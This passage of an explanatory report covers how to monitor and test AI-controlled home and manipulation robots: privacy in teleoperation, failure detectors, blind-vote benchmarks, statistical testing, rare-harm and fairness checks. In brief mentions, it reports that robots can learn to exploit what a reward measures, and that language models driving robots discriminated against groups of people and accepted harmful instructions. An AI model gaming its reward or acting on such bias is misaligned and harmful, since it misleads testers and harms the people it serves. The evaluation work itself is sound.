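The privacy protections help but are incomplete. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring leaves letters on the table readable, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it on its own either. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can hear through the robot, and blurring doesn't keep a conversation in the next room private. Blurring could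 also make the work less safe if an operator passing someone a cup can't tell whether that person is looking.

1X wants recordings of the sessions because they also train its model. It says that owners can opt out, and that it neither sells the data nor builds profiles from it, according to a statement in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The article also reports a worry from an online forum that police with a warrant could order an operator to search an empty house. That is speculation, but a mobile robot with a camera and hands does raise the question of who besides the owner can order a session. Børnich concedes that a security breach is always possible. Defenders answer that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes, which is a fair point, but the robot stays after the work is done. Guests and children haven't agreed to the sessions,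 and may not know what the coloured lights mean.

Booked sessions also conflict with the handover described at the start of this section. Consent works best when the owner decides in advance, but somebody should take over a stuck robot within seconds. If a robot with Expert Mode gets stuck with a full saucepan while the owner is out, it either waits for permission or lets a stranger take control without it. An owner could give standing permission for emergencies, with the camera limited to the robot's hands, but somebody would have to define an emergency, and the detector's false alarms would give operators access when there was none.

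### Giving control back

When the person lets go, the arm may be in a position the policy has rarely encountered, and the policy's inputs may include several seconds of images from the person's movement. The next chunk of actions can jerk the arm away or undo the repair. Backing the arm into a familiar position before returning control, as RaC's operators do, should help. The fading drafts in RoboPrompt should also help, because they return control to the policy over several chunks.

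One version of the SAFE detector adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score can never fall. After one alarm, it may set off another as soon as the policy resumes, even if the repair was good. VLA-FAIL's smoothed score does fall, but slowly. Resetting the score avoids these repeat alarms but discards evidence that the run is difficult. With or without a reset, the 5% target no longer applies after a takeover, because developers calibrate on runs that nobody interrupted.

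The evidence for the whole loop consists mostly of demonstrations. In one VLA-TuG demonstration, the alarm came before a simulated robot could put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. Software paused the policy, moved the gripper left and resumed, and the run succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues say they did not evaluate this part. A proper test would count how often the policy finishes the task after getting control back, and how often it needs another intervention within a minute.

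When a person takes over, the record should include the reason, which a video often doesn't show. Bıyık objects that many methods treat every intervention as the same penalty, and instead models when people intervene and when they choose not to. A one-tap choice between "about to fail", "wrong task" and "I didn't like that" would take the operator a second and identify which of the three problems later training should fix.

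### Runs that succeed in a way the person dislikes

All these detectors learn to recognize failure from success labels or from successful runs, and a crushed bag that reaches the person is a success under both. The policy's activations also look normal and its action chunks are consistent with each other, because it squeezes the bag smoothly and confidently, as most of its demonstrations did. A detector trained only on those demonstrations might even rate the careful edge grip as more anomalous, since that grip is rarer in them.

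There are two partial leads. FAIL-Detect's false alarms in changed settings were often on runs that finished the task slowly or with a jitter, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these should perhaps count as failures. So the detector was responding to how the robot did the task, though only to clumsiness. Tian's slides describe the other lead, a monitor in which a vision-language model flags that the gripper is contaminating the water in a cup and sends the warning to a safety filter. The slides give no accuracy figures.

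A developer could also use SAFE's method with runs labelled as liked or disliked instead of successful or failed. SAFE used 60 labelled runs per real task, so the labelling work is modest. It is unknown whether the VLA's activations differ between successes that people like and successes that they dislike. If they don't, only the person watching can detect a disliked success, and the robot will have to make it easy for them to tell it to stop.

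## Testing whether the robot does what people want

A test that counts only deliveries will pass a robot that crushes the bag, and so will a detector trained on success labels. Developers need to measure how the robot does the job as well as whether it finishes. They also need to repeat the tests after each round of training, because fine-tuning can remove abilities the previous version had. The table gives a workable test plan for one task, the bag handover.

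| Question | What to run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new version better? | Old and new versions from the same 57 starting layouts | 114 |
| Which version do people prefer? | The same pairs, with a judge who doesn't know which version is which | None extra |
| Do requests change the behaviour? | 20 layouts, each with "quickly" and then with "carefully" | 40 |
| Does it cope with changes? | New wording, new bags and new layouts, 40 runs of each | 120 |
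| Does it hurt anyone? | A dummy hand in the gripper's way | 300 |
| Does it serve everyone equally well? | Five handovers to each of 20 people | 100 |

At two minutes a run, including resets, the 674 runs take about 22 hours.

### Success rates with honest intervals

If the robot delivers 18 bags out of 20 intact, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. That range is a 95% Wilson interval:

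(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, this one still gives a sensible range when every run succeeds. With 100 runs, the range is at most about 10 percentage points either side.

Many published tests use few runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found 89 papers with real-robot experiments, of which 19 never gave the number of runs. Among papers that reported runs per condition, the most common number was 10. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows that 9 successes in 10 runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

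The number of runs needed to compare two versions of a policy rises steeply as the gap between their success rates narrows. According to *Physical AI*, telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 runs of each. Testing both versions on the same layouts helps, because only the layouts where one succeeds and the other fails count as evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs if the versions get different results on 30% of layouts. The better version would then succeed on about 14 of the 17 layouts where the results differ, and chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about 1% of the time.

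*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) tested every policy three times on each of 28 layouts, for 420 runs in all. The researchers restored each layout from a reference photograph and rotated the order of the policies, which matters because motors warm up and daylight changes over a session. The operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy.

A developer who checks the results after every few runs and stops once the new version is ahead will too often pick a winner by luck. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give a test that allows early stopping. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

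evidence ← evidence × (1 + ξ × (new version's score − old version's score))

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen using only earlier pairs. The developer stops and declares the new version better if the evidence reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With ξ at 0.5 and the new version scoring 0.5 higher in every pair, the evidence reaches 20 after 14 pairs.

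The method needed up to 70% fewer runs than fixed-size tests, and graded scores distinguished policies faster than success labels did. It accepts any score with fixed limits, such as smoothness of motion, so a developer could probably use it to compare grip force too.

### Blind votes

People also notice things that nobody thought to measure. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collects such judgements through a network of seven universities. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives their network addresses but not their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs one policy after the other from closely matched starting positions. They then score each run's progress from 0 to 100, vote for the one they preferred, and write down why.

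Turning votes into a ranking is harder than it is for chatbots, because evaluators invent the tasks and some are far too hard for any policy. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for difficulty. Atreya and colleagues sort comparisons into groups of tasks, which their software infers from the votes, and use

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_t ν_t × s_A,t × (1 − s_B,t)

where ν_t is the share of tasks in group t and s_A,t is the chance that policy A does well on them. If A does well 70% of the time and B 30%, A alone does well in 49% of comparisons and B alone in 9%. On a task where those chances are 2% and 1%, a vote reveals almost nothing about ability.

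RoboArena's first 612 comparisons covered seven policies. To check the ranking from votes, evaluators also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, for 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from votes matched the ranking from all 4,284 runs better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because both rankings came from the same tasks.

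Evaluators regularly gave both runs the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. Preference votes therefore reflect how the robot does a task, which progress scores miss.

RoboArena has since grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), dated 17 July. In June, Pertsch (2026) said in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen evidence of manipulation and taken steps against it. Some teams also volunteered as evaluators and then left assigned comparisons unfinished, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

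Unfinished comparisons can distort a blind test if evaluators recognise their own policy by the way it moves. If two policies are equally good and an evaluator abandons half the comparisons that their own policy is losing, that policy will appear to win 67% of the time. The leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer effort that pays its evaluators, ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October. No system completed more than 13% of tasks in any category. Success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. The main ranking uses whether each run succeeded, so, unlike a vote, it distinguishes two successes from two failures. But it ignores which of two successes people liked better, so anyone testing how a robot carries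 out a task should look at the votes too.

### The same scene with opposite requests

A robot may be gentle because someone asked it to be or because it always is. A tester can find out which by running the same layout twice with opposite requests.

Hong and colleagues set their pass marks before testing. To judge whether the arm had kept its distance from an obstacle, their software drew a straight line between two points on the arm's path and measured how far the arm strayed from it. A deviation of more than 15.01 cm counted as a wide detour. They scored request-following separately from task success because, after ordinary fine-tuning, the robot could do the task but was hardly better than chance at doing it the way people asked.

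With two options, a robot that ignores every request still scores 50%. It is clearer to report the shift:

shift = rate of wide detours when asked for them − rate when asked for direct paths

A robot that ignores the request has a shift of zero. In the real-robot tests described earlier, the robot obeyed 37 of 40 requests with their method, a shift of 85 points, and 21 of 40 with ordinary fine-tuning, a shift of only 5 points.

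Results from Torne and colleagues illustrate how testing a robot on only one request can hide its failure on another. In their simulated nut task, a policy trained on demonstrations and successful runs had a throughput of 0.71 when the target was the right peg and zero when it was the left. Their own policy had a throughput of 1.19 for the right peg and 1.24 for the left.

The size of the change also matters. A robot that grips with 20 newtons when asked to hurry and 19 when asked to be careful has responded, but nobody would feel the difference. Testers should therefore report newtons, centimetres or seconds along with the percentages. They should also measure with a sensor that was not used in the reward, since a robot can learn to exploit whatever the reward measures.

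### Changed wording, objects and layouts

One test rewords a request and checks that the robot still does the same thing. A model that ignores language would also pass, so the result is informative only alongside a second test, which gives the robot the opposite request and checks that its behavior changes accordingly.

In the available results, success rates drop sharply when the scene changes. On The Colosseum, an older simulated benchmark with a similar name to Nguyen and colleagues', changing one factor cut success by a third to a half, and changing them all cut it by more than three quarters, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. The same survey describes Bench2Dex, a simulated benchmark for two-handed robots, where the best policy succeeded in about half its runs under matched conditions and a fifth under combined changes. A different policy performed best under the combined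 changes.

Overall scores can hide such reversals. *RoboColiseum* (2026), another benchmark, scores instruction following, manipulation, spatial reasoning and robustness separately. Its top two policies are almost level overall, at 77.54 and 76.92 out of 100, but the second leads on spatial reasoning and the first leads on the other three. Results also vary between tasks. After fine-tuning on the same 100 demonstrations per task, one policy in RoboColosseum opened a drawer in every run but never got a marker into its holder. Another never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of runs.

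*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 40 runs per kind of change are enough to see roughly which changes hurt performance most, but that showing a particular change hurts performance takes about 101 runs with it and 101 without. In tests on new objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of runs. Twenty bags with five runs each make a reasonable screening test, but estimating the average success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 different objects.

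### Harms too rare to appear

If a robot makes 300 handovers without pinching anyone, its true rate of pinching could still be as high as 1%. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a robot completes 300 test handovers without pinching anyone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its pinch rate is 0.99%. In a household that asks for 20 handovers a day, a rate of 1% would mean a pinch about every five days. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 handovers without a pinch, or 100 hours at two minutes each, and the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the model. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, so 300 runs on one robot with one operator are weaker evidence than 300 runs spread over several robots and operators.

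Testers can learn more about a rare danger by staging it. Suppose a hand strays into the gripper's way in one handover out of 50, and the robot pinches it 10% of the time. In 300 ordinary runs, testers have a 55% chance of seeing no pinches. With a dummy hand in the way every time, they would see about 30 pinches in 300 runs. To estimate how often pinches would happen in real use, testers then have to multiply the staged rate by how often hands stray there, which only monitoring can measure.

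Testers should also count the runs they stop. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned policies, evaluators stopped testing one policy on a microwave task after nine of 25 runs and another on a drawer task after one run, for safety reasons. Any run that an evaluator stopped to prevent damage scored zero progress, the same as a run in which the robot never moved, so a buyer cannot tell from the average score alone whether a robot was dangerous or inactive.

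### Different people

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on robot tasks given as text, varying the description of the person involved. Models called people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". They discriminated directly in tasks that included choosing a facial expression, keeping a distance, assigning work and rescuing people. They also accepted harmful instructions, such as taking away someone's mobility aid.

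No robot moved in these tests, and the models are now old, so the findings don't show how a current VLA would treat people. But the question has become more pressing because general language models now control robots directly. Nguyen and colleagues made 901 comparisons between such a model and a VLA. The language model got further in 394 and the VLA in 265.

A developer can easily repeat the text test by changing only the description of the person and checking whether the plan changes. Some changes to the plan are right, such as a lower handover for someone in a wheelchair, so a person has to review them. Physical tests need many people rather than many runs, just as tests of new bags need many bags. Five handovers to each of 20 people might show that the robot reaches too high for everyone who is seated. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 95% success for one group and 85% for another, takes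 about 140 people per group.

Satisfaction can differ between groups with the same success rate. Testers should therefore ask the person who took the bag how satisfied they were, and keep those answers separate from the answers of people who watched a video.

### How simulated scores and developers' own trials mislead

A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, but its scores may be far from those on a real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Simulated scores can also be too high. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched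 the recording of every claimed success.

Simulators are better at ranking policies than at predicting success rates. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. *MESA* (2026) also broadly agrees with RoboArena for models fine-tuned on MESA's simulated data, but models trained on real data scored too low on MESA to rank. Neither result shows that a simulator can rank policies by gentleness, which depends on contact forces that simulators reproduce poorly.

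Developers' own trials have a different weakness, because the developer picks the task, the objects and the moment to stop, and usually knows which policy is running. Even in a careful blind test, someone still has to make some of these choices. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimate of the five VLAs in every task category in RoboColosseum's test without fine-tuning. But several people worked on both MolmoAct2 and RoboColosseum, and the models for two of the robots were trained on MolmoAct2's datasets. The blind evaluators couldn't have knowingly favoured MolmoAct2, but the setup may have suited it.

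### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

The most important thing for a buyer to request is test results on its own robot and objects, after its own fine-tuning. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in RoboColosseum before fine-tuning and first afterwards, so a public leaderboard is a poor guide to how a model will perform after fine-tuning. A factory that does its own fine-tuning may also have to run these tests.

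For each task, a buyer should ask for:

- the number of successes and runs, with the interval and the definition of success, which the developer should have written down before testing. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) proposes a similar minimum record, with per-task results and the rules for partial credit;
- the name of whoever scored the runs, and whether they knew which policy was running;
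- the measured change in behaviour for each pair of opposite requests;
- every run that someone stopped, with the reason, and the number of staged hazards;
- recordings of all the runs, including the failures.

A regulator should also ask who took part in the tests and which version of the model they tested. If the company has retrained the model since, it should have to show which tests it repeated. Three thousand successful handovers by last spring's model don't establish that this autumn's model still waits for a person to take hold of the bag before letting go.
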